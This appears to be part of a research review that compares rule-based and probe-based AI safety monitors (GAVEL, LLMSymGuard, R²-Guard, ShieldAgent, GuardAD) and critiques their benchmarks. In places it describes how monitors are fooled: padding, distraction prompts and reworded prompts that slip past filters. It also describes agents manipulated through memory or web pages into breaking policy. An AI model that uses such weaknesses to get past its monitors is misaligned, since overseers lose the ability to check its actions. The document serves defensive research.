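GAVEL applies its rules to a presence vector, a list of 23 zeros and ones. When a concept's score passes its threshold at any token, the concept's entry becomes 1, and in most of the experiments it stays 1 for the rest of the conversation.

| Misuse category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (attacks on databases) | Write database query AND incorrect query syntax |
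| Delusional thinking | Conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR pose as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Racism | Create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | Engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR pose as human) |
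| E-commerce scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any directive |

The vector doesn't record where a concept occurred, so unrelated parts of a conversation can together satisfy a rule. Suppose a user asks for a report on beekeeping and, ten turns later, asks how to save it as a PDF. The assistant has created content and told the user to click a button, which satisfies the phishing rule. A shorter window would prevent this false alarm, but it could miss a romance scam that builds trust for fifty turns before mentioning money. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest adaptive windows as future work.

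Two of the concepts are almost harm classifiers themselves. One of them, "hate speech", is the main condition in the rules for racism and anti-LGBTQ content, and the other conditions narrow it down. For these categories, GAVEL is much like a small harm classifier with written restrictions added.

For operators who want to adjust the monitor's sensitivity, GAVEL also computes a soft score. For a rule that joins k concepts with AND, the score is the geometric mean of their scores:

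(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

The soft score is the geometric mean of the concept scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. If the concepts were independent and their scores calibrated, the probability that both are present would be 0.36, so the soft score ranks conversations but is not a probability. Rozenfeld and colleagues choose it partly because one missing concept should lower the score sharply. This works best for short rules. If one concept scores 0.05 and the rest score 0.99, a two-concept rule scores 0.22 and a four-concept rule scores 0.47. The operator therefore needs a separate threshold for each rule. The formula also covers only AND, while six of the nine rules contain an OR.

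### GAVEL against a single classifier

The test covers the nine categories in the table. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges, and the researchers set aside 50 of them to choose thresholds. GPT-4.1 also wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. For racism, these include questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. GPT-5 then checked the conversations.

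The control is a single classifier, trained on 1,000 misuse conversations per category, that assigns attention outputs to the nine misuse categories. Rozenfeld and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.99 for GAVEL and 0.97 for the control. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed, was 96% for GAVEL and 92% for the control. GAVEL raised false alarms on less than 1% of the related harmless conversations, and the control on 7%.

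| Category | Balanced accuracy: control | Balanced accuracy: GAVEL | False alarms: control | False alarms: GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 82% | 97% | 35% | 0% |
| SQL injection | 97% | 94% | 3% | 0% |
| Delusional thinking | 93% | 95% | 7% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 98% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | 75% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Racism | 95% | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| Tax scam | 99% | 92% | 1% | 2% |
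| Romance scam | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 89% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of GAVEL's advantage comes from the phishing and elections categories. Across the other seven, balanced accuracy averages 96.4% for GAVEL and 95.6% for the control, and both have an average AUROC of about 0.99. Part of the remaining gap comes from where the thresholds were set. On e-commerce scams, the control ranked misuse above harmless conversations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, so a lower threshold would have removed most of its errors there.

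The control also had no harmless conversations to learn from. Neither did GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues consider a practical advantage because nobody has to collect them. But developers normally train single classifiers on both harmful and harmless conversations. A classifier trained on emails about bank accounts only from phishing conversations hasn't learned to distinguish innocent ones, so a false-alarm rate of 35% is not surprising. The experiment shows that rules can beat a classifier trained without harmless examples, but leaves open whether they would beat one trained with them.

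On ordinary conversations, GAVEL instead raised more false alarms than the control. It flagged 8.8% of a sample from UltraChat, a collection of assistant chats generated by ChatGPT, while the control flagged 3%. On a separate collection of everyday dialogues, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the control flagged none. Oddly, GAVEL raised more false alarms on UltraChat than on conversations written to be confusing. One possible reason is that nine rules that each misfire on 1% of chats can together flag almost 9%. Another is that UltraChat contains many writing tasks, which already satisfy the "create content" half of several rules.

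GAVEL's figures also vary between experiments. Its false-alarm rate on e-commerce conversations is 0% in the main results, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the test of different activations. The e-commerce rule, read literally, covers an honest shop assistant that asks for a delivery address and suggests a payment app, so the higher figures are plausible. A gap of a few points between two monitors in this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

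### Comparisons with text monitors

The other monitors in the test scored lower mostly because their developers had built them for different jobs. OpenAI's moderation service was almost perfect on racist and anti-LGBTQ content, but its balanced accuracy on delusional thinking, elections and all three scams was 50%, no better than guessing. Its average of 69% mainly reflects which subjects its policy covers. Llama Guard 4, a text classifier from Meta with a broader policy, averaged 93% without any training on the nine categories, slightly better than the control and about 3 points below GAVEL.

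The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge the same conversations. When it wasn't given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, GPT-4 caught an average of 92% of the misuse and flagged 0.1% of the harmless conversations. GAVEL caught 94% in this comparison and flagged 1%. Much more capable models have replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so a current judge would probably do at least as well. For misuse that is visible in the text, these results give no reason to expect rules to be more accurate than a language-model judge, though GAVEL costs far less to run.

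GAVEL's lead was clearest when the researchers tried to mislead the monitor by burying misuse in unrelated chatter or inserting instructions meant to distract the judge. GPT-4 missed much of this misuse, while GAVEL missed little. The presence vector helps because later chatter cannot remove a concept that has already passed its threshold. For the same reason, padding might cause more false alarms in harmless conversations, but the researchers measured only detection. None of the attacks was designed to keep GAVEL's concept scores low.

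The concept texts are in English, but GAVEL worked about as well on Spanish and Mandarin conversations in the four categories the researchers tried. They also used the same texts and rules with three other small models. They had to train a new detector for each one, so another developer can reuse the texts and rules but not the detector.

### How far the test data favour GAVEL

GPT-4.1 wrote both the texts used to train the detector and the conversations used to test it. A model tends to express a threat or an attempt to build trust in a recognisable style, and a detector can learn that style along with the concept. The control had the same advantage, so this doesn't obviously distort the comparison, but it makes both look more accurate than they would be on misuse by real people.

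Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend building a rule by starting from a specific kind of misuse, choosing a few concepts that describe it, and joining them. This is sensible engineering, but it means that they selected the concepts with these categories in mind, which is a bigger problem for GAVEL than for the control. In the SQL injection rule, for example, the concept "incorrect syntax" is close to the category itself. It is defined to include conditions that are always true, such as 1=1, which are a standard trick in these attacks. The rule could miss an injection written as a valid query without that trick, and it might flag a student who asks for help with a broken query.

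The thresholds also depend on the test categories, because the researchers set them using the 50 reserved misuse conversations per category and 20 checked conversations for each concept. This can let leaked information affect the alarms, as in the earlier newsletter example.

Two further experiments go beyond the original categories. In one, an automated tool generated new concepts, texts and rules for three public datasets. GAVEL then caught 76% of phishing requests, 97% of politically risky texts, 91% of hateful statements about ethnic groups and 98% of those about gay people. The researchers report no false-alarm rates for these datasets, and a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100%. They could have measured false alarms on at least one dataset, ToxiGen, because it also contains harmless statements about the same groups.

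The other experiment measured both detection and false alarms, using an assistant that secretly promotes a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. The rule requires a healthcare topic, deception or promotion, and an attempt to build trust or play a role. GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such conversations and flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones, while GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged none. GAVEL's detection rate was well below its average on the first nine categories, which suggests that subtler misuse is harder for it to detect. Four of the rule's five concepts were new, so the original list of 23 could not have expressed it.

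### Propaganda or just election writing?

The election rule fires when the model creates content and the subject is electoral politics. The definition of creating content covers posts, articles and reports, and the definition of electoral politics covers elections, parties and candidates. A neutral guide to voter registration meets both conditions. Even with perfect concept detectors, the rule would flag every such guide, every news summary about a candidate and every school essay on voting systems.

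GAVEL nevertheless flagged only 1% to 2% of the harmless election conversations. The simplest explanation is that few of them contain a writing task. If the harmless users mostly asked questions about elections while those misusing the model asked for articles and speeches, the rule could separate the two groups without detecting propaganda. The other monitors' results fit this explanation. GPT-4 caught only 66% of the election misuse when it relied on its own judgement, and the control caught about 62%, so many of these conversations may not look especially harmful.

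When GPT-4 received the definitions behind the rules, it caught 85% but also flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations. It apparently found content about electoral politics in many conversations where GAVEL's detector did not. GPT-4 may have counted any written answer as created content. Or GAVEL's "create content" score may cover something narrower than its name suggests, such as persuasive writing. In that case, the alarms would be more accurate than the written rule, which would misdescribe them.

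A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Testers would ask the monitored model for several hundred neutral voter guides, news summaries and essays, along with the same number of misleading campaign texts, and compare the alarm rates. A company that wants no election writing could use the rule as it is. A rule meant to catch only propaganda would need another concept, such as a false claim about a candidate, and the detector for that concept would have to separate false claims from true ones.

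### Rules over features that nobody named in advance

In LLMSymGuard, Aswal and Hudelot took their concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of writing texts for each one. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, recorded while the model processed 1,500 harmful prompts. Of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, 473 were active enough to use. The researchers discarded 339 of these for responding mostly to punctuation, common words or fixed phrases. One feature fired on the word "here", which appeared in the standard opening of every prompt.

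That left 134 features with some recognisable meaning, but each fires strongly on prompts from several harm categories. For 131 of them, these include "Illegal and Dangerous Activities", a category that covers a large part of the training prompts. A rule that joins two such features therefore can't be translated into anything as plain as "threaten AND taxation". The autoencoder was also trained only on harmful prompts, so nothing in its training encouraged features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

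Aswal and Hudelot then tried several rules that combine or count active features. Their test set has 250 harmful prompts from a public dataset and 250 harmless ones written by GPT-4.1.

| Monitor | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features fire (AND) | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature fires (OR) | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
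| At least 10 firings, stricter density rule | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The OR rule hardly distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and does little better than raising an alarm at random on 92% of prompts. Counting the features that fire works better, and the best rule requires eight to fire on the same token. Requiring more features makes a false alarm less likely, so detectors that are unreliable individually can be useful together. But "eight of these 134 features fired" is a poor explanation for an alarm, even though every step of the calculation is visible.

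Aswal and Hudelot rank the monitors by TPR minus FPR, which gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. The token-vote rule ranks first with 57.2 points, compared with 39.2 for Llama Guard. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations with 100 unsafe ones, the token-vote rule would raise about 79 correct alarms and 2,138 false ones. Llama Guard would raise 39 correct alarms. It had no false alarms on 250 harmless prompts, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could be around 1%. To tell which monitor is more accurate, we would need the token-vote rule's detection rate at a similarly low false-alarm rate.

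Even the 78.8% is probably too high. The researchers searched a grid of thresholds and counts for the best settings and describe no separate validation set. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different sources, so features could respond to differences in style. The experiment is best treated as a first attempt on a tiny model. Using a later layer and training the autoencoder on ordinary text as well might produce more specific features.

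### Fixed rules and learned heads on the same scores

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use a grammar task to compare a written rule with a model trained on the same concept scores, a comparison missing from both GAVEL's and LLMSymGuard's experiments. The coordinates of an activation vector are partly arbitrary, because two models with identical outputs can store the same information in a rotated, stretched or shifted form. Lee and Kondor prove that a family of probes with a limited number of parameters can be unaffected by all such changes only if it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, which let a probe respond to how two concepts occur together.

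The task is to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Each pair combines a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, so the rest of the sentence can't reveal the answer. Let s be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and define v the same way for the verb. The product s × v is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. A weighted sum of s and v can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, for example by accepting only "both singular", which gives a balanced accuracy of 75% if all four are equally common.

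Lee and Kondor first trained simple probes for properties such as number and tense on Pythia-410m, a small research model. They then compared several ways of using them:

| Method | Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Probe scores after a threshold | 80.5% |
| Linear head | Probe scores | 70.5% |
| Quadratic head | Number scores and their products | 86.3% |
| Linear probe | Raw activations of both words | 69.5% |
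| Bilinear probe | Raw activations and their products | 73.0% |

The written rule beats the linear head by 10 points because the linear head lacks the right form for combining the concepts. The quadratic head has the right form, as the rule does, and beats the rule by almost 6 points. It can use the soft scores, so an uncertain "plural" counts for less than a confident one. For a monitor, this suggests choosing the form of the combination from knowledge of the problem, then fitting the weights to data if there are enough labels.

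The quadratic head also outperformed both probes on raw activations, using 9 inputs against about 3,000 for the bilinear probe. An ideal classifier on the activations could not have done worse than the quadratic head, so named concepts help here because training data are limited. However, the concept probes had extra labels for every grammatical property, and the bilinear probe multiplies only matching coordinates of the two vectors. If the model represents "plural" as a mixture of many coordinates, the necessary product includes pairs that this probe never computes. A small neural network on the raw activations would have been a stronger baseline.

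Adding more concepts doesn't always improve a learned head. In a larger version of the test, Lee and Kondor used 60 scores from 30 probes, which gives a full quadratic head 1,830 product terms. Trained on 4,000 pairs, that head reached an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data but 0.87 on new pairs. On the new pairs, a restricted head built around a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.96, and the linear head reached 0.76.

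Products help much less with rules built with AND. When the target was a conjunction of three properties of one word, such as "noun AND plural AND object", linear heads had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. Quadratic terms added between 0.2 and 2 points, and cubic terms at most 0.1. GAVEL's rules use only ANDs and ORs, so a weighted sum of its 23 scores could probably imitate many of them closely.

Lee and Kondor include one safety task where the interaction matters. The task is to detect refusal mistakes, where the model either complies with a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. On 600 test cases, a linear head over a risk score and a refusal score reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.974 for a quadratic head. The separate probes reached 0.999 and 0.992, so nearly all the linear head's errors came from how it combined their scores. The comparison doesn't include a hard rule, but with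 probes this accurate, a rule that flags cases where exactly one of the two scores is high might have done just as well.

### Polynomials without named concepts

Polynomial terms can also improve a single classifier directly. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained truncated polynomial classifiers on activations to predict whether a prompt is harmful. Such a classifier begins as a linear probe and adds terms of increasing degree:

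score = b + w · h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ

Here h is the activation vector, k runs from 2 to 5, and r runs from 1 to 64. Each u is a learned direction and each λ a learned weight. Training fits and freezes the linear part first, then does the same for the terms of each higher degree in turn, so the monitor can stop after any degree and still have a usable score. It uses only the linear probe for clear cases and computes further terms when the result is uncertain. In tests on one model, this kept most of the accuracy of the full polynomial with only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

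The gains over a linear probe were small. On WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to deceive safety filters, the linear probe had F1 scores of 83 to 88 across four language models, and the full polynomial raised them by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The polynomial also slightly outperformed ordinary small neural networks of the same size on all four models. The difference between validation and test data was much larger than the gain from a more complex probe. The polynomials scored 97 to 98 on the validation data and 84 to 89 on the test data.

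Oldfield and colleagues present their classifier as more interpretable than a neural network because anyone can compute exactly how much each pair of coordinates contributed to the score. For a request for nuclear bomb instructions, the score after the second degree was 18.11, and the pairs they highlight as the largest contributors added 0.005 each. An explanation would need thousands of such pairs, and the coordinates have no names. The researchers acknowledge that the result is hard to read and suggest applying the method to sparse-autoencoder features. The method would be much like the quadratic heads in the grammar test if it were applied to the scores of labelled concept probes instead.

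### Separating the effect of the concepts from the effect of the rules

A composed monitor can differ from a single classifier because it reduces the activations to a few named concepts and because it combines them by a fixed rule. Measuring these effects separately requires a third monitor, a learned head on the same concept scores. Comparing this head with the classifier on raw activations shows the effect of the concepts, and comparing it with the fixed rule shows the effect of the rule. In the grammar test, replacing the bilinear probe with a learned head on the concept scores gained 13 points, and then replacing that head with the hard rule lost 6 of them.

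Nobody can yet make this calculation for GAVEL, because its published results cover only the rule and a classifier trained without harmless examples. Filling the gap would take fairly little work. Developers could train a small head on GAVEL's 23 scores and retrain the classifier on both harmful and harmless conversations, using data from the same generator for each. They would then test the rule, the head and the classifier on conversations from real users.

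Testers should also freeze the list of concepts before anyone chooses the test categories, to check whether existing concepts can cover a new kind of misuse. For instance, a tester could ask someone who has never seen the test conversations to write a rule for fake charity appeals, perhaps "build trust AND payment tools AND tell the user to send something". The test conversations should include appeals from genuine charities, which also build trust and ask for money.

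## Experiments with weighted rules over text classifiers and agent actions

The rules in GAVEL and LLMSymGuard, which use a model's activations, only combine or count yes-or-no answers. R²-Guard and ShieldAgent instead give each rule a weight and calculate probabilities, but their concept scores come from text classifiers or from checks by a language model and software tools. Their results are therefore evidence on whether a probabilistic rule layer improves a monitor, but not on whether probes can supply its input. R²-Guard is especially useful because its tests include a version with the same scores but no rules.

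### Fifty-two rules about harm

The published version of *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) combines five existing guardrails, which are classifiers that screen text going into or out of a language model. Four of them, OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, LlamaGuard and Aegis, supply scores for 35 categories, such as hate, violence and self-harm. The fifth, ToxicChat-T5, has no categories in the rules, so it presumably contributes to the direct score for "unsafe".

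All 35 direct rules have the form "this category implies unsafe". The 17 indirect rules connect categories to each other. In most of these, a narrow category implies a broader one, as when instructions for self-harm imply self-harm. Others are doubtful in general. For example, one rule has profanity implying insult, although people often swear without insulting anyone, and another has criminal planning implying violence, which is wrong for most fraud. Each indirect rule connects categories from the same guardrail, so none connects OpenAI's self-harm score with LlamaGuard's.

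R²-Guard tests whether knowledge about how harms relate improves the overall score. None of its rules contains an AND, and every category is already a kind of harm or offence, so it does not test whether a monitor can detect a harm such as phishing from a combination of innocent parts, as GAVEL does.

### How an indirect rule changes the result

The Markov logic formula becomes much simpler when all the weights are very large, because worlds that break a rule then have almost no probability. If the text is safe, the direct rules leave only the world with no harm category. If it is unsafe, every combination that obeys the indirect rules remains possible. The result is

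odds of "unsafe" = u / (1 − u) × S / N

where odds are a probability divided by its complement, u is the direct score for "unsafe", S is the probability that the categories obey all the indirect rules, and N is the probability that no category is present. S and N treat the categories as independent.

Suppose a text has a direct score of 0.4 and a score of 0.5 for self-harm instructions. The table shows the probability of "unsafe" for two possible self-harm scores. The indirect rule is that self-harm instructions imply self-harm.

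| Self-harm score | Highest score | Direct rules only | Direct and indirect rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The indirect rule works as a consistency check on the classifiers. It makes little difference when the two category scores are compatible, but it removes much of the increase when they conflict, because a text that contains self-harm instructions should also score high for self-harm.

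S is never smaller than N, because a text with no harm categories satisfies every indirect rule. Very strict rules can therefore raise the probability of "unsafe" above the direct score, but they can never lower it below that score.

### Results on six datasets

Kang and Li measure accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate. The curve shows how precision changes as lowering the threshold catches more unsafe cases. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores roughly the share of unsafe cases in the dataset, so the same score can mean different things on different datasets.

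Five of the six datasets are public. Kang and Li wrote the sixth, TwinSafety, as pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels. For example, asking for the chemical formula and properties of cocaine is labeled safe, while asking where to find it is labeled unsafe. Some labels are debatable, such as "unsafe" for a sentence about someone who killed a bird with a stone for fun.

R²-Guard's average AUPRC was 0.882, compared with 0.772 for LlamaGuard alone. An ensemble that takes the highest of the same category scores averaged 0.833, which is a more informative comparison. The 2024 preprint by Kang and Li had lower figures, 0.869 for R²-Guard and 0.816 for the ensemble, because both methods used only three guardrails. The table gives the published results and the best of the five individual guardrails for each dataset.

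| Dataset | Best single guardrail | Highest score | Direct rules | Direct and indirect rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.927 |
| ToxicChat | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.910 |
| XSTest | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
| Overkill | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.933 |
| BeaverTails | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| TwinSafety | 0.773 | 0.642 | 0.661 | 0.780 |
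| Average | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.882 |

The full rule set beat the ensemble on every dataset, and most of the gain came from the indirect rules. But the ensemble is a weak baseline: on three datasets it did worse than one of its own guardrails, because a single oversensitive classifier can raise the highest score. On TwinSafety, the rules scored almost 14 points higher than the ensemble but less than one point higher than Aegis alone. On average, R²-Guard scored 2.7 points higher than the best guardrail for each dataset, although a developer would not know in advance which guardrail that was.

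A fairer test of the rules would compare them with a logistic regression fitted to the same scores, because the regression could learn to give unreliable classifiers less weight. Kang and Li do not include one, though they do test Logic Tensor Networks, which approximate logic with arithmetic on degrees of truth. These averaged only 0.835. This suggests that the method of calculation matters as well as the rules, but the paper gives little detail on its setup of this baseline.

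The separate contributions of direct and indirect rules are also uncertain. Indirect rules alone averaged 0.436, which is close to guessing. According to the formula, these rules should leave the direct score for "unsafe" unchanged, as should setting every weight to zero. Yet on OpenAI's dataset, the version with zero weights scored 0.854, while the version with only indirect rules scored 0.275. The researchers may have left out the direct score when they tested the rule types separately.

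Another experiment tested every combination of OpenAI's service, LlamaGuard and Perspective. Judging by the scores, the test data were probably OpenAI's again. Adding LlamaGuard to OpenAI's service lowered the ensemble's AUPRC from 0.870 to 0.854 without rules, but raised it slightly with rules, from 0.907 to 0.911. Rules also helped when all the scores came from one guardrail, raising AUPRC by 3.7 points for OpenAI's service, 4.0 for LlamaGuard and 1.0 for Perspective.

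### Whether the weights need learning

Kang and Li fit the rule weights either to simulated category scores or to real labelled examples. On BeaverTails, the weights learned from real examples were larger for rules about strongly correlated categories (a correlation of 0.80), so they reflect patterns in the data. The preprint described the two methods as equally good on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but the published version reports that real examples improved results further. Some of that improvement could come from leaked information in the scores.

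Both methods beat a version in which every rule had a weight of 1. However, 1 turns out to be a poor choice, as a test of fixed weights on OpenAI's dataset shows:

| Weight of every rule | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 0.925 |
| 1,000 | 0.928 |
| Learned from simulated scores | 0.927 |

A weight of 1,000 makes a rule effectively strict, and it worked as well as learned weights. The learned weights averaged 5.57, so much of their advantage over a weight of 1 may come from being larger. At least on this dataset, R²-Guard did not need the main feature of Markov logic, the ability to treat some rules as more reliable than others. A developer with no labelled data could give every rule the same large weight, which would also be easier to audit than 52 different weights.

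### Altered prompts and missing false alarms

Kang and Li also tested R²-Guard and the ensemble on harmful prompts that automated tools had altered to get past safety filters. R²-Guard detected 98.7% of them, and the ensemble detected 74.7%. This test contained only unsafe prompts, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

All monitors used a threshold of 0.5, which does not give them equal false-alarm rates. Suppose a text has a direct score of 0.4 and scores 0.05 in each of ten harm categories. The ensemble uses the highest score, 0.4, so it raises no alarm. Strict direct rules increase the probability to 0.53, which triggers an alarm. R²-Guard also detected all the original, unaltered prompts, while the ensemble detected 88.3%, so part of R²-Guard's lead may come from flagging more text of every kind.

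The ensemble's result also seems out of date. It is the same in the preprint and the published version, although the published ensemble should include Aegis, which detected 83.3% on its own. An ensemble that takes the highest score should detect at least as much as any of its members at the same threshold.

R²-Guard did much worse on two further sets of prompts that a language model had reworded. It detected 58% of the prompts in one set and 38% in the other. The ensemble detected 56% and 28%, and Aegis alone detected 83% and 30%. Kang and Li point out that rewording sometimes made the request less harmful, so not every missed prompt is a mistake.

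### New categories and newer guardrails

Kang and Li added four categories to R²-Guard one at a time (hate, sexual content, harassment and violence) to show that it can adapt to a changed policy. Each step needed a classifier for the new category and some new rules, but the rest did not need retraining, and the monitor performed well on the categories it had so far. The ensemble could adapt just as easily by including one more score, so the experiment shows the benefit of separate categories more than that of probabilistic rules.

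The rule layer itself takes only about 6 milliseconds per prompt when it uses probabilistic circuits. A version that used only ToxicChat-T5, OpenAI's service and a small classifier called Detoxify took 0.4 seconds in total, less than a third of LlamaGuard's time. It was also more accurate than LlamaGuard on all three datasets in that test.

LlamaGuard and the other baselines date from 2024 or earlier, so R²-Guard's lead over them is mostly of historical interest. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) still tests on four of the same datasets. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports F1 scores of 85 to 87 on BeaverTails and 90 to 94 on responses to XSTest prompts for the newer Qwen3Guard models that check complete responses. On the same two tests, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports 83 and 77 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. These figures do not show whether the newer models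 beat R²-Guard, because its results are in AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, while F1 depends on one. R²-Guard was also tested on XSTest's prompts, not on responses to them.

General-purpose models have also become strong competitors. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of guardrails for text, images, audio and video, two of the top three were general-purpose models with no special training as guardrails. The paper also warns that a high safety score can come from flagging content indiscriminately, the same weakness seen in Kang and Li's test of altered prompts.

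Rules may help less when the classifiers are better. On XSTest, the two extra guardrails in the published version raised the ensemble's AUPRC from 0.810 to 0.895, and the gain from rules fell from 7.2 points to 2.1. On Overkill, the gain fell from 4.0 points to 1.8. The gain grew on OpenAI's dataset and TwinSafety, where the extra guardrails made the ensemble worse. Nobody seems to have tested the same rules on the scores of a current guardrail.

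### Rules for an agent's actions

ShieldAgent, by Chen and colleagues, monitors an agent's actions on websites, such as deleting a file or buying a product. Its rules come from documents such as the staff handbook of the software company GitLab. The language model GPT-4o extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source, then translates it into logical rules. It repeatedly revises the rules to make vague ones more specific and merge duplicates, and human experts can correct the result.

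One of the GitLab rules forbids the agent from deleting confidential data if the user is not authorised. As with GAVEL's phishing rule, the printed version contains a mismatch. The list of conditions uses "user_authorized", but the formula uses "is_authorized_user". A person would recognise these as the same condition, but a program might not.

Before the agent deletes something, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion and plans how to check their conditions. It can search the agent's earlier steps, ask a small model a yes-or-no question, or call a moderation service. Once every condition is marked true or false, a Markov logic network compares the situation in which the agent acts with the same situation in which it does not. ShieldAgent allows the action if

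P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where the operator chooses ε. Chen and colleagues compare the two because the probability of a single situation is usually unstable, and a fixed threshold on it could cause many false alarms.

Suppose the deletion breaks one rule with a weight of 2 and no rule requires it. The probabilities are then 12% for acting and 88% for not acting, a difference of −0.76. If the weight is 0.3, they are 43% and 57%, a difference of −0.15. With ε at −0.2, ShieldAgent blocks the first deletion and allows the second. When rules only forbid actions, this is equivalent to adding up the weights of the broken rules and blocking the action if the total exceeds a limit.

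These probabilities reflect how much the rules matter and don't include uncertainty about the facts. If a check leaves a 60% chance that the data is confidential, ShieldAgent still has to record a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues also include rules that connect facts to each other, such as one that private data belongs to GitLab's "red" class, and expect these rules to compensate for mistaken facts. But the comparison holds all facts fixed, so these rules change both probabilities by the same factor and can't affect which is larger.

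Weights have a clearer purpose here than in R²-Guard, because some automatically extracted rules are inaccurate and strictly enforcing every rule would block harmless actions. Chen and colleagues therefore learn the weights from labelled or simulated cases, so unreliable rules count for less.

### ShieldAgent's results

The main benchmark has 3,110 records of agent sessions on six websites, half safe and half unsafe. Chen and colleagues produced the unsafe ones by manipulating either the agent's memory or the web pages it visited. In one baseline, GPT-4o receives the whole policy and gives a single verdict. In another, rule-by-rule checking, GPT-4o assesses each rule separately, and any answer of "violated" raises an alarm. The third, *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), turns safety requirements into a plan and then into program code that checks the agent's actions. The table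 averages the results for the two kinds of manipulation.

| Monitor | Accuracy | FPR | Violated rules found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| Rule-by-rule checking | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions, these figures imply that ShieldAgent detected about 87% of the unsafe ones and rule-by-rule checking about 80%. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from false alarms. Rule-by-rule checking needed about 29 queries per session. If each query independently had a 0.6% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, about 16% of safe sessions would trigger an alarm.

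Weighted rules could reduce this problem, but the paper includes no test of ShieldAgent without them. ShieldAgent also has better tools, specially trained checking models and a memory of earlier successful checks, and any of these could explain its lead. Comparing ShieldAgent with a version that uses the same true-or-false facts but raises an alarm for any broken rule would isolate the effect of the weights.

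The 90.1% is rule recall, the share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identifies. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the rules it identifies were in fact violated, which an auditor would also need to know. The benchmark also favours rule-based monitors, because each attack aimed to break at least one of the extracted policies. It contains few tests, if any, of harmful actions that the policy documents do not cover.

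ShieldAgent also had the highest accuracy on three other benchmarks, with 91.1%, 94.1% and 86.9%. According to a caption, the category figures for the last of these, AgentHarm, "have been slightly perturbed", by 0.1 in alternating directions. The caption gives no reason. Changes this small do not affect the comparison, but published results should not contain them.

In a live test, ShieldAgent gave feedback to a web agent while the agent worked. The share of completed GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half still broke a policy. With rule-by-rule checking, the share was 32.0%.

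### The same method in driving

*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted rules to cars driven by a language model with camera input. Image-recognition software supplies facts such as "a cyclist is approaching in front", and a Markov logic network uses the last four time steps to determine which safety constraints apply. If the planned action breaks one, the monitor describes the constraint to the driving model and prompts it to decide again.

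On a benchmark of accident scenes, the monitor cut the average accident rate of three driving models from 69% to 37%, compared with 58% for an earlier system with fixed traffic rules. GPT-4o judged from each model's answers whether an accident would follow, so the rates do not count real or simulated collisions. The monitor worked best with four time steps, but it beat the earlier system even with one, so its advantage does not come only from looking further back.

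The results also depended heavily on the response to an alarm. For one driving model, forcing the car to stop or slow down lowered the accident rate to 29%, but the model's task score fell from 42 to 38. Asking the model again instead gave an accident rate of 36% and a task score of 52. Like the ShieldAgent paper, this paper does not compare weighted rules with strict versions of the same rules.

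### Replacing the classifiers with probes

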